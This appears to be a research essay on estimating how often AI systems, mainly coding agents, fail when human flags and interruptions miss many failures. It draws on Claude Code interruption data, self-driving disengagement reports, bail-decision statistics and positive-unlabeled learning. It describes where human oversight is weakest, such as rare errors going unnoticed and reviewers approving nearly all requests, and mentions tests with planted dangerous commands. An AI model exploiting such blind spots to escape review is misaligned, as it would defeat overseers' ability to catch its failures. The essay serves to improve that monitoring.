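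If those figures carried over to real work, an agent that proposed dangerous commands at a constant rate would get about 70% fewer refusals late in a session. They may not carry over exactly, since the testers weren't working on their own projects, and those who had seen 50 requests may have differed from the rest. Anthropic was also using the results to justify replacing the requests with an automated check. Still, its usage data fit the same pattern. Users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Most commands are presumably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but it does mean that people get a lot of practice in approving requests.

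### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, even when they look at every item. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported this for visual search in 2005, and researchers have also studied it in radiology and airport baggage screening. A better AI system makes failures rarer, so people may notice a smaller share of them.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) first reanalyses an earlier experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and others. The students knew what proportion of each batch were blasts. As blasts became rarer, students missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. When blasts made up 10% of the images, students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average.

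A majority vote among seven students made misses slightly more common. Voting helps when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, but each student was slightly more likely to miss a blast than to catch it. A company that responded to rare failures by adding reviewers and going with the majority could therefore catch a smaller share of them.

Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, which the app used to give feedback and award prizes. The other two-thirds supposedly needed labels, and blasts always made up 20% of them. The researchers varied only the share of blasts among the feedback images, which was either 20% or 50%.

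When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, participants missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts in the images they had to label and raised false alarms on about 10% to 15% of the other cells. At 50%, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. The images to be labelled, and therefore the true share of blasts among them, were the same in both cases. Two companies could run the same AI system and get different flag rates because one shows its reviewers more failures during training.

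The participants seem to have missed many blasts because they wanted more evidence before saying yes, not because they saw nothing. Some of them gave a probability instead of a yes or no. With 20% blasts in the feedback, majority votes among nine people missed 28% of the blasts. When the researchers averaged nine people's probabilities and rescaled them using the images with known answers, the miss rate was about 9%.

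This mechanism differs from the one in Lijo's model, where reviewers save time by checking less. DiagnosUs set no time limit, and participants who wanted a prize had an incentive to be accurate. The two mechanisms could easily operate together. Reviewers who demand more evidence also raise fewer false flags, so an improving system can receive fewer flags because it fails less, people notice a smaller share of its failures, and they wrongly flag fewer of its sound outputs.

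The strength of the effect for AI failures is uncertain. Judging a cell image takes a glance, while a code review may take half an hour and involve running the program. On the other hand, blasts made up at least 10% of the images in these experiments, and many AI systems fail less often than that.

### Interruptions of a coding agent

A rising flag rate can be hard to interpret, as data on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, show. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the share of turns that users interrupted. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%.

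The most experienced users interrupt the agent nearly twice as often as new users. A change in how people supervise is a likelier explanation than the agent failing nearly twice as often for experienced users. A new user who approves each action can stop a bad command by refusing it, which doesn't count as an interruption. Newer users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Once a user has turned approvals off, interrupting is the main way left to object. Anthropic adds that experienced users may have a better sense of when to step in, or may attempt harder tasks. The rise in interruptions could therefore come from a higher d, a higher p, or objections being logged as interruptions instead of refusals.

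Many interruptions also have nothing to do with an error. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 of them by cause. The most common reasons were:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| The user already had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to do the next step, such as testing | 7% |
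| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

Even the top category mixes the agent's mistakes with facts the user forgot to mention. If all the interruptions in that category, and no others, flagged failures, a 9% interruption rate would mean flagged failures in about 3% of turns. This estimate is rough because the published reasons aren't broken down by experience.

The average interruption rate also depends on who is using the product. Suppose new users interrupt 5% of turns and experienced users interrupt 9%. If new users went from half of all turns to three-quarters, the overall rate would fall from 7% to 6% without any change in the agent or in anyone's habits. Such a shift is plausible because the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

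Anthropic also published figures for its own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. The two changes together are better evidence of improvement than a fall in interventions alone, because staff paying less attention would not obviously raise the success rate.

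The success rate, however, depends on Claude's judgment of which sessions succeeded and which tasks were difficult, and a model reading a session may overlook the same subtle errors that the user overlooked. The success rate also covers only the hardest tasks, while the interventions are averaged over all sessions. Together, the two figures make it likely that the agent got better. They don't show how many failures the staff missed, or that the agent failed 39% less often, which is what the fall in interventions would imply if d had stayed constant.

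Comparisons between easy and hard tasks have a similar weakness. Of the individual actions that agents took through Anthropic's API, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Both numbers are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. If the gap is real, humans are less often watching the work where errors are probably most likely.

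Comparisons over time became even harder in August 2026, when Anthropic began making an automated check the default on several plans. The check uses a classifier to allow safe actions and block risky ones, usually without asking the user. It blocked 89% of the planted commands in the test. User refusals should therefore fall sharply after August even if the agent proposes as many dangerous commands as before, because the classifier now stops many of them first.

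### Self-driving disengagements

California's disengagement reports are probably the longest public record of this problem, covering more than a decade of people taking over from self-driving cars. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode when "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. An event therefore entered the record only if the car detected its own failure or a person judged it necessary to step in.

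Some companies applied the definition differently from others. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) note in a safety report for the British defence laboratory Dstl that some manufacturers left out takeovers they considered unnecessary. Yet the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". A company that read the rule broadly would look worse than one that read it narrowly, even if their cars drove identically.

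The share of manual takeovers that prevented a collision can depend heavily on which takeovers are counted. Bloomfield and colleagues cite simulations by Google and Waymo in which about one in five of the reported takeovers would have ended in a collision. In the later Waymo study described above, which counted every takeover, the share was below 0.1%, though the cars and the simulations may also have changed.

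According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the lowest rate achieved by any manufacturer fell from 195 disengagements per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. The cars may well have improved, but a company could also lower its rate by driving on easier roads or by changing the point at which the car hands over control. Drivers might also intervene less as they come to trust a car, even if its software is unchanged.

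A driver who trusts the car makes fewer needless takeovers, which does no harm, but may also fail to make necessary ones. The reports can't separate these two effects. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that improvements in the automation most likely weaken drivers' ability to step in when needed, because drivers pay less attention to the road and are slower to believe that they need to act. The disengagement rate then falls partly because the safety driver has become less effective.

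This is one reason Zhao and colleagues reject the disengagement rate as a measure of safety. They also point out that some dangerous situations end well by luck, without the car or the driver noticing them. Judging companies by the rate would give them an incentive to reduce disengagements instead of danger, and the easiest way to reduce disengagements might be to tell drivers to wait longer before taking over.

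Zhao and colleagues also object that a falling trend describes a series of software versions, while the safety question concerns the latest one. This would be a problem even if drivers noticed everything. An update can make a car worse, and a forecast based on earlier versions will not reflect that until new failures occur. They do consider disengagement data useful for planning road tests and studying near misses.

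The same ambiguity arises when a person is driving. In *Learning from Disengagements*, Hans and Adamy (2025) studied 25 trainees who drove cars in Las Vegas from a remote control station, with a safety driver in the vehicle. Over more than 14,000 km, interventions per 100 km fell steeply during a trainee's first 400 km and then levelled off. Hans and Adamy interpret this as a learning curve, which is plausible because beginners make mistakes such as braking too late for signs. They counted only interventions where the trainee was at fault, which deals with false flags. But the count omits errors that the safety driver let pass, and safety drivers may relax as a trainee gains experience. Only 16 of the 25 trainees had driving data beyond 500 km, so the later rates could also be lower if weaker drivers had left.

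The rules that replaced disengagement reporting in April 2026 take effect in stages. The California DMV says the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". They had also stopped covering some of the most advanced driving. When the DMV released the last full year of reports, it noted that companies did not have to report disengagements for cars operating under a deployment permit. Once a company moved from testing to commercial service, its commercial miles dropped out of the record.

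The main replacement is a report of system failures, meaning malfunctions that prevent the car from reliably doing its part of the driving. Manufacturers and other commenters had asked for this measure to avoid reporting routine takeovers. It should reduce false flags but does less about missed failures, because in cars with a test driver, a company has to report a malfunction only when the driver takes over in response.

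The other new measures depend on human attention to different degrees. Police can now issue a notice when a self-driving car breaks a traffic law, but an officer has to see the violation. A driverless car stuck in a lane is harder for its operator to overlook. Sensors record hard braking, so its detection rate is the closest to constant. If a company's recorded rate of hard braking per mile halves over a year on similar roads, its cars really are braking hard less often.

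## Comparing reviewers of different strictness: selective-labels methods

Changes in who reviews an AI system make its flag rates hard to compare, but differences between reviewers can also be useful. If two people review similar outputs and one objects far more often, the gap comes from the reviewers. Under some conditions, an analyst can use that gap to infer some of what the reviewers' decisions hid. Researchers have developed this idea furthest for bail hearings, where judges see similar defendants but release very different shares of them.

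### Bail decisions and contraction

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The court records whether a released defendant fails to appear, but nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have appeared. This is the original form of the selective labels problem, and it makes it hard to tell whether software would make better decisions than judges do.

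Software tested only on released defendants could look accurate and still do badly on everyone else. Judges release people who seem safe, partly because of things that aren't in the file, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, point out that this affects regulation too. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and an accuracy figure based only on observed outcomes may be wrong.

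*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way around this called *contraction*. The method starts with the most lenient judge's list of released defendants and uses the software to shorten it.

Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random. Judge A, the most lenient, releases 90 of her 100 defendants, and 18 of them fail to appear. Judge B releases 70 of his 100, and 12 fail to appear. To find out whether the software would do better than Judge B, an analyst would:

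1. Take Judge A's 100 cases and set aside the 10 defendants she jailed.
2. Have the software rank the other 90 from most to least risky.
3. Remove the riskiest 20, leaving 70, which is how many Judge B released.
4. Count the failures to appear among those 70. The court has all their outcomes, because Judge A released them.

If 8 of the 70 failed to appear, the software would have produced 8 failures per 100 cases at Judge B's release rate, compared with his 12.

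The comparison is fair only if the court assigned the cases at random, since otherwise Judge A's defendants might have been safer. The judges must also differ in leniency, because if every judge released 70 there would be nobody to remove. And the court must record every release, including those after which nothing happened, or the analyst would not know how far to shorten the list.

Contraction also can't estimate results at release rates above the most lenient judge's, so Judge A's cases can't show how the software would do if it released 95 defendants in 100. Even at 70 in 100, the method assumes that the software would have jailed the 10 people Judge A jailed. If the software would have released six of them and jailed six others instead, the count of 8 could be off by as many as six in either direction. The error is therefore likely to be small when the most lenient judge jails few people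 and the software mostly agrees with her about whom to jail.

### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

Contraction compares decision-makers at a given release rate. It doesn't estimate the share of all defendants who would fail to appear if released, which corresponds to an AI system's failure rate p.

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) checked whether New York City judges treated equally risky Black and white defendants differently. To do this, they needed the misconduct rate that would result if every defendant were released. They started from an imaginary "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. If the court assigned her cases at random, the misconduct rate among the people she released would be close to the rate for all defendants. Because no such judge exists, they plotted misconduct rates against release rates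 for real judges and extended the curve to a release rate of 100%.

Their data covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges, who released 73% of defendants overall. New York rotates judges through courtrooms and shifts rather than assigning them by lottery, and defendants usually see whoever is on duty shortly after their arrest. Arnold and colleagues checked whether lenient judges got different kinds of defendants than other judges in the same courtroom and shift, and found little sign of it.

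The answer depends on the shape of the curve. Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, reran the extrapolation on summary data from the same cases and compared it with a range calculated without any assumption about the curve. "Misconduct" here means failing to appear or being arrested again.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
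| Misconduct among those actually released | 32.9% | 26.9% |
| If everyone were released: straight line | 40.0% | 33.5% |
| If everyone were released: quadratic curve | 42.8% | 36.2% |
| If everyone were released: line fitted locally | 43.6% | 35.0% |
| If everyone were released: no assumed curve | 32.3% to 43.5% | 28.1% to 39.2% |

All the extrapolated rates are higher than the rate among people released, as expected if judges tend to jail the riskier defendants. The choice of curve changes the estimate by about three or four percentage points, and without a curve the range is 11 points wide.

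To get that range, Kolesár and colleagues calculate a lowest and a highest possible rate for each judge. The lowest assumes that nobody the judge jailed would have misbehaved, and the highest assumes that all of them would have. Because defendants are randomly assigned, every judge's cases come from the same population, so the true rate must lie within all of these ranges. The local estimate for Black defendants falls a tenth of a point outside the overlap. Sampling error could easily account for that gap, but the estimate is clearly at the edge of what the data allow.

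### Judges with and without AI advice

A randomized trial can answer some questions without any curve. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) consider a trial in which a judge sees an AI recommendation in a random half of cases and always makes the final decision. They count two kinds of error. The records show when a judge releases someone who then misbehaves, but not when a judge imposes cash bail on someone who would have behaved well without it.

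Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 cases, with these results:

| | Judge alone | Judge with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Released and failed to appear | 100 | 90 |
| Released and appeared | 600 | 630 |
| Cash bail, so behaviour on release unknown | 300 | 280 |

With AI advice, the judge made 10 fewer mistaken releases per 1,000 cases. The judge also imposed 30 fewer needless bails, a number we can infer without knowing which bails were needless. The trial split the cases at random, so both halves should contain the same number of people who would appear if released. The judge released 30 more of these people with the AI's help, so 30 fewer of them must have faced cash bail. In total, the AI advice prevented 40 errors per 1,000 cases.

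Only the difference between the two error totals is identified, in the sense used earlier. The judge alone could have made anywhere from 130 to 400 errors, and the judge with AI advice anywhere from 90 to 360, but the difference is 40 in every case.

If L is the cost of a needless bail relative to a mistaken release, the change in total cost is

(1 + L) × (change in mistaken releases) − L × (change in releases)

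With L = 1, this gives 2 × (−10) − 20 = −40. D'Amour, who derives this version, notes that it uses the same two quantities as contraction: the share of cases that were released and the share that were released and went wrong. A team that already tracks both would only need to add random assignment and choose L.

The trial has no group in which the AI decides alone, but an analyst can run the AI on every past case to see what it would have recommended. As with the lender's loan officers, the missing outcomes matter only for people whom the AI would have released but on whom the judge imposed bail. Each of those cases could count for or against the AI, so if both kinds of error are weighted equally, the width of the range for the difference in error rates is twice the share of such cases.

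Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this to their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, with 1,891 first-arrest cases. The "AI" was the Public Safety Assessment, a simple formula that scores defendants on their age and criminal history. In 9.4% of all cases decided without the scores, the judge imposed cash bail although the formula recommended release. That half of the trial alone would give a range about 19 percentage points wide. In the half with scores, the share was 7.4%, so the judge's decisions revealed more of the outcomes needed to assess the formula. Using both halves narrows the range to 15 points or less.

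The formula did not noticeably improve the judge's decisions. None of the differences in error rates was statistically significant, although the estimates were fairly precise. Used alone, the formula would have imposed needless bail more often than the judge did. This can be established despite the missing outcomes because most disagreements went the same way. In 20.7% of all cases in the half without scores, the formula recommended bail but the judge released the defendant, whose later behavior was therefore recorded. The judge imposed bail when the formula recommended release in only 9.4% of cases, so the formula could have avoided a needless bail in at most that share.

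Whether the formula was worse than the judge overall depended on the outcome and on how bad a needless bail is considered relative to a mistaken release. For new violent crime, the judge was better whenever a needless bail was counted as at least 0.35 times as bad. For failure to appear, the judge was clearly better only at 1.63 times or more. The researchers also tested Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on the same cases without running a new trial, and found that it was also harsher than the judge. Llama 3 is far behind current models, and the data were interim results from about 40% of enrolled cases, so the method is of more lasting interest than the results for either system.

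### Interruptions as bail decisions

When a developer interrupts an AI's action, nobody finds out what would have happened if it had run, just as nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A permissive developer is like a lenient judge because letting more actions run reveals more outcomes, as releasing more defendants does.

All three methods can be applied to AI agents if a company assigns tasks to developers at random and records every action they allow. With contraction, the company could take the actions its most permissive developer allowed, have an automated permission check remove the riskiest ones, and compare the remaining harm with the harm from actions a stricter developer allowed. It could extrapolate across developers to estimate how much harm the agent would do if nobody interrupted it. It could also show developers an AI monitor's warnings in a random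 half of sessions to test whether the warnings reduce errors, both harmful actions that developers allow and harmless ones that they stop.

The ranges for an automated check acting alone could be quite narrow. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, so a check could allow something they refused in at most 3% of cases. If both kinds of error are weighted equally, the range for the difference in error rates would be at most 6 percentage points wide. That might still be too wide to be useful, because dangerous commands are probably much rarer than 3%.

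Two differences from bail make these results less reliable. A court notices when a defendant doesn't turn up, but a harmful code change can run unnoticed for weeks, so the methods estimate only the harm that somebody would notice. Interruptions also change what the agent does next, while the bail methods assume that one decision doesn't affect other cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this assumption more plausible. A company could similarly look only at the first risky action in each session.

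Some actions are so alarming that every developer stops them, so comparing developers can't show what those actions would have done. Doctors face a similar problem when they withdraw life support from patients they expect not to recover, because they can't then learn whether those patients would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' judgments of what would have happened. It notes that the usual statistical corrections are hard to justify here, because the decision rests on the same kind of prognosis that the model is supposed to assist, and perhaps on bedside impressions that nobody recorded. A software company can often do better by replaying the stopped action in a copy of the system to see what it does.

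### Silence, when nobody recorded the checking

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that occur only if someone approves the action. If a reviewer stops a deletion, the harm it would have caused never occurs. A bug in an unread file exists whether or not anyone looks, and a reviewer can still find it later. Missed failures should therefore be the easier problem, but most flag logs lack some information that the bail records contain.

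Courts record every release, so an analyst knows that a released defendant with no recorded failure to appear did appear. With a flag log, which usually records only objections, the analyst can't tell whether the reviewer examined an unflagged output or nobody opened it.

Suppose a company assigns the coding agent's outputs at random to two reviewers, who each get 10,000. One flags 3% and the other 1.5%, with false flags already removed. Random assignment means both reviewers face the same failure rate p, so

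3% = p·d₁ and 1.5% = p·d₂

Dividing one equation by the other gives d₁/d₂ = 2. The first reviewer catches failures at twice the rate of the second, though with this many outputs, chance alone leaves a margin of roughly 1.6 to 2.4. Since d₁ can't exceed 100%, p must be at least 3%. Nothing else follows, and all of these fit equally well:

| Failure rate | First reviewer catches | Second reviewer catches |
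|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 50% |
| 7.5% | 40% | 20% |
| 30% | 10% | 5% |
| 100% | 3% | 1.5% |

Adding more reviewers doesn't help, because a third reviewer with a flag rate of 2% adds one unknown as well as one equation. Extrapolation doesn't work either, because it requires knowing how far each reviewer is from checking everything. A judge's release rate shows how far she is from releasing everyone, but a reviewer with a flag rate of 3% could be checking every output or only a tenth of them.

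A company that randomly assigns outputs to two review tools can still use the ratio to learn which tool leads people to catch more failures, and by what factor. It can also use the ratio to adjust a trend in flags for a change in who is reviewing, as long as each person's detection rate stays the same.

### Silence, when the log records what was examined

Suppose the company's software also records which outputs each reviewer examined, and that an examination reveals every failure. An examined output with no flag is then sound, and the problem has the same form as bail. Three reviewers get random shares of the outputs and choose for themselves what to examine:

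| Reviewer | Outputs examined | Failures found, as a share of all outputs | Failures among examined outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 2.4% | 12.0% |
| B | 50% | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| C | 80% | 6.3% | 7.9% |

The failure rate p is the share of outputs in which a reviewer would find a failure if they examined every output. The more outputs these reviewers examine, the smaller the share of those outputs in which they find failures, which suggests that they start with the outputs that look most suspicious. The 12% failure rate among the outputs A examined is therefore probably far too high as an estimate of the agent's failure rate.

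Extending the third column to 100% gives different answers depending on the method:

- **A quadratic curve through all three points** gives 6.8%.
- **A straight line through B and C** gives 7.3%. Going from 50% to 80% examined added 1.5 points, so another 20% should add 1 point.
- **No assumption** gives 6.3% to 26.3%. C found failures in 6.3% of all outputs, and the 20% that C didn't examine could all be sound or all be failures.

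Arnold and colleagues extrapolated the misconduct rate among released defendants, which corresponds to the last column of the table. A quadratic curve through that column gives 7.1%. The two quadratics differ because the first implies that a reviewer who examined nothing would find failures in 0.3% of outputs, which is impossible. There is no special reason to believe any one of the curves, but they all use data from C, who checked unusually thoroughly, so only a fifth of the outputs are left to guess about.

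The quadratic through the third column and the straight line differ only on that last fifth of outputs. The quadratic implies that 2.5% of them are failures, and the straight line implies 5%. This number may be easier to argue about than the shape of a curve. For example, if C's suspicions are at all better than chance, the outputs C skipped should fail no more often than the ones C examined, which would put p between 6.3% and 7.9%. Kolesár and colleagues use a similar assumption for bail, that judges release lower-risk defendants first.

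If A and B were the only reviewers, the range without assumptions would be 4.8% to 54.8%. A company that wants a precise estimate therefore gains more from having one reviewer examine nearly all of a random batch than from adding several reviewers who each examine a fifth.

Extrapolation also magnifies chance errors. With 10,000 outputs per reviewer, the quadratic estimate of 6.8% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between it and the straight-line estimate. With 1,000 each, the standard error is about 2 points. *Discrimination Against Immigrants in the Criminal Justice System* (2022) gives the same warning about the bail version, which requires several judges, each with enough cases for their rates to be measured precisely.

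### Reviewers who differ in skill

The example assumed that reviewers catch every failure in the outputs they examine, but the experiments described earlier suggest that they miss some. Extrapolation doesn't correct for these misses. If A, B and C each catch only 40% of the failures in what they examine, the extrapolated 7.3% is the share of outputs with a failure that such reviewers would catch if they examined every output, and the true failure rate is about 18%.

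The problem is worse if reviewers' skill varies with the amount they examine. Suppose C gets through 80% of the outputs by reading faster and therefore catches only five-sixths of the failures in them. C then finds failures in 5.25% of all outputs instead of 6.3%. The straight line gives 5.6%, well below the earlier 7.3%, and nothing about that figure looks wrong. The quadratic gives 4.5%, which is less than C has already found, so the analyst would know there was an error.

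The same problem can affect interruptions. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example in which three judges each decide whether the same 1,000 people are liable for negligence. Of these people, 600 were negligent and 400 were careful. The judge who finds the most people liable (59%) wrongly blames only 20 of the careful ones, while the judge who finds the fewest liable (51%) wrongly blames 180. Ranking the judges by the share of people they find liable would be misleading, because the judge at the top of the ranking is the least likely to blame a careful person. Likewise, a developer who interrupts an agent more often than a colleague does may have a lower tolerance for risk, or may be better at recognising dangerous commands.

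Real judges differ in more than strictness. If they didn't, they would all rank cases in the same order and differ only in where they drew the line, so a strict judge would never release someone whom a more lenient judge would jail. Kolesár and colleagues cite data from an appeal court in São Paulo, where several judges rule on the same case. In pairs made up of one judge from the most lenient tenth and one from the rest, the two disagreed in the expected direction in 3.8% of cases and in the opposite direction in 0.6%. Data from prosecutors in Massachusetts also conflicted with a common ranking in three of nine courts.

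The range for releasing everyone doesn't depend on a common ranking. If everyone goes free, it no longer matters whom each judge would have released first. But a company is more likely to ask what would happen if its reviewers became somewhat more permissive, and there the ranking matters a great deal. Kolesár and colleagues compare two ways of releasing more Black defendants in New York:

- If the most lenient tenth of judges took every case, about 53% of the additional people released would misbehave. Random assignment is enough to establish this, because those judges already handle a fair sample of cases.
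- If the other nine-tenths had to match the lenient judges' release rate, the figure could be anything from 0% to 100%, because they might choose defendants whom nobody currently releases. Assuming that they would refuse at most 2.5% of the people whom the lenient judges release narrows it to between 45% and 58%.

The 2.5% limit comes from the São Paulo panels, so applying it to New York bail judges means assuming that they disagree about as much as Brazilian appeal judges do. An AI company could measure disagreement among its own reviewers by giving two of them the same outputs. Without such data, the company can predict what would happen if its most permissive developer supervised every session, but not what would happen if it told the other developers to interrupt less.

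Reviewers can also affect the outputs. Bail judges are a convenient case because they make one decision and then hand the defendant on to other people. A developer who supervises a coding agent also writes its instructions, and clearer instructions may lead to fewer failures. Randomly assigning tasks doesn't prevent this, because p can still differ between developers whose tasks are alike. The company could avoid the problem by having the agent finish its work before anyone knows who will review it.

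### When all the experts agree

All of these methods rely on disagreement between reviewers, so they help little where reviewers always decide the same way. For those cases, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) suggests treating the experts' unanimous decision as the missing outcome. The method first trains a model to predict the experts' decisions. If the model gives a case less than a 5% chance of receiving the decision that would reveal its outcome, the method records the outcome the experts evidently expected. For all other cases, it uses real outcomes.

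The researchers tested this method on data from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first report about each of 47,305 children. The county learns whether an investigation would lead to foster care only if a call worker decides to investigate. Adding the assumed outcomes made no overall difference to the predictions' accuracy, probably because the workers were rarely that consistent about dismissing a call. It helped in a second test, where the researchers replaced some of the data with simulated decisions and outcomes. But they had built the simulation so that the consistent decisions were always right, so this result shows only that the method can help when its main assumption holds.

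*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to cases that only one expert assessed, as is usual in a flag log. The extended method checks whether a confident prediction of the experts' decision rests on the past decisions of many people or of only one or two. The paper also warns that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that the data alone can't rule this out.

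When reviewers all interrupt the same action, their agreement can be good evidence of an error. If every developer stops a command that would erase the company's main database, an analyst can reasonably count the command as harmful without running it. Unanimous silence is much weaker evidence that an action is correct, because reviewers are also silent about errors that nearly everyone misses. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 11 of 12 participants failed to fix the hardest bug to catch, which merged back-to-back gym classes. An analyst who treated their agreement as proof that the code was sound would have been wrong.

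## Statistical models of feedback that depends on quality

Comparing reviewers requires several people who review similar outputs, but many companies have only one stream of feedback, from whoever chose to respond. An analyst can still try to correct the bias in that feedback by modeling how the chance of a response depends on the quality of the output. Economists, survey statisticians and medical researchers have used such models for decades, but each model needs at least one assumption that the feedback can't confirm.

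### Logs that contain only flags

Machine-learning researchers call a log of flags *positive-unlabeled data*. A "positive" is a member of the class of interest, here the failures. Every flagged output is a positive, and the unflagged outputs include both sound ones and missed failures. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, compare this to medical records, which list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but usually not the ones a patient doesn't have.

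The best-known way to get a failure rate from such data comes from Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. They assume that every failure has the same chance of getting a flag, whatever it looks like. If x stands for everything the log records about an output, such as its length or the files it changed, then

P(flag | x) = d · P(failure | x)

An analyst can estimate the left side by training a classifier to tell flagged outputs from unflagged ones. Its predictions will understate the probability of failure by the same factor, d, for every output. The outputs with the highest predicted chance of a flag are therefore also the most likely to be failures, so a team looking for missed failures can start with them without knowing d.

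The analyst does need d to get the failure rate. One way to estimate d is to find a recognisable kind of output that always fails and calculate the share of those outputs that reviewers flagged. Suppose 325 of the coding agent's 10,000 outputs crash, and reviewers flagged 130 of these (40%) along with 170 other outputs. If reviewers notice 40% of all failures, then the 300 flagged outputs come from a total of 750 failures (300 / 0.4), which is a failure rate of 7.5%.

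Elkan and Noto instead estimate d by averaging the classifier's predictions over the flagged outputs. This gives the right d if one can always tell from the recorded features whether an output is a failure. They tested the method on simulated data with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points. They labelled a random 20% of the positives, so the true d was 20%, and their estimate was 19.3%.

The average can be badly wrong when the features are less informative. If the classifier in the coding example had only whether a program crashed as a feature, the average would be about 18% instead of 40%, and the estimated failure rate would be 16%. Elkan and Noto also consider using the highest prediction, which would give the correct 40% here, but a single extreme prediction is more affected by chance than an average.

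### When some failures are easier to notice

The equal-chance assumption fails in the original version of the coding example, where reviewers noticed 80% of the 325 crashes and 10% of the 400 subtle failures. An analyst can recognise only the crashes as failures from the log, and would therefore set d to 80% and conclude that the agent had produced 375 failures, about half the true number of 725. Averaging the predictions is only slightly more accurate, giving an estimated failure rate of 4.3% when the true rate is 7.25%.

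In practice the error will usually go in this direction, because the failures software can identify with certainty tend to be the ones people notice most easily, so they make reviewers look more observant than they are.

*Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* (2023) describes how the assumption can fail when the flagged and unflagged failures contain different mixtures of types. In the coding example, crashes make up 87% of the flagged failures but only 15% of the missed ones. An analyst could estimate a separate d for each type, and dividing the 260 flagged crashes by 80% and the 40 flagged subtle failures by 10% does give 725. But to estimate the 10%, the analyst would need a set of outputs known to contain subtle failures, and the log doesn't include one.

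Without the equal-chance assumption, d also depends on x. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) shows that the chance of a flag for any given kind of output is then the product of two unknowns, the chance that the output is a failure and the chance that someone flags such a failure. More detailed features divide outputs into narrower kinds, but both chances remain unknown for each kind.

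Bekker and Davis describe models with a milder assumption, that positives are less likely to be labeled the more they look like negatives, as when a disease with few symptoms goes undiagnosed. If d rises steadily with how clearly an output looks like a failure, the classifier still ranks outputs correctly. A flag log can therefore help people find failures even when it gives a poor estimate of how many there are.

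The ranking can also go wrong if reviewers neglect a whole category. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies medical data in which researchers count untested patients as healthy. Doctors test women too rarely for cardiovascular disease, so a model trained on such records may recommend testing them even less often. Similarly, if reviewers rarely check an agent's documentation, a classifier trained on their flags will treat documentation as safe. Chang and Wiens correct for this partly by using the record of who was tested, but an ordinary flag log doesn't record which outputs someone examined.

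### What thumbs-up counts add

A thumbs-up button gives the analyst some known successes as well as known failures. Suppose 2% of outputs get a thumbs-up and 4% get a thumbs-down, and that people rate honestly. These are some of the possibilities:

| Share of outputs that are sound | Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond | Share of unrated outputs that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
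| 80% | 2.5% | 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 4% | 8% | 51% |
| 33% | 6% | 6% | 33% |

Each row reproduces both counts exactly. In the top row, 2.5% of the 80% who are satisfied is 2%, and 20% of the 20% who are dissatisfied is 4%. The same counts could come from a quite good product whose unhappy users complain readily, or from a bad product whose users all respond equally often.

Statisticians have three main ways of choosing among such rows, and each fills in a different part of the table.

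A *selection model* first describes quality, then how the chance of a response depends on it. These two parts correspond to the two middle columns. James Heckman published the classic version in 1979. It has one equation for the outcome and one for whether anyone observes it. Each equation includes an unobserved influence, and the two influences can be correlated. For instance, a user's frustration might both reflect a bad answer and prompt a click.

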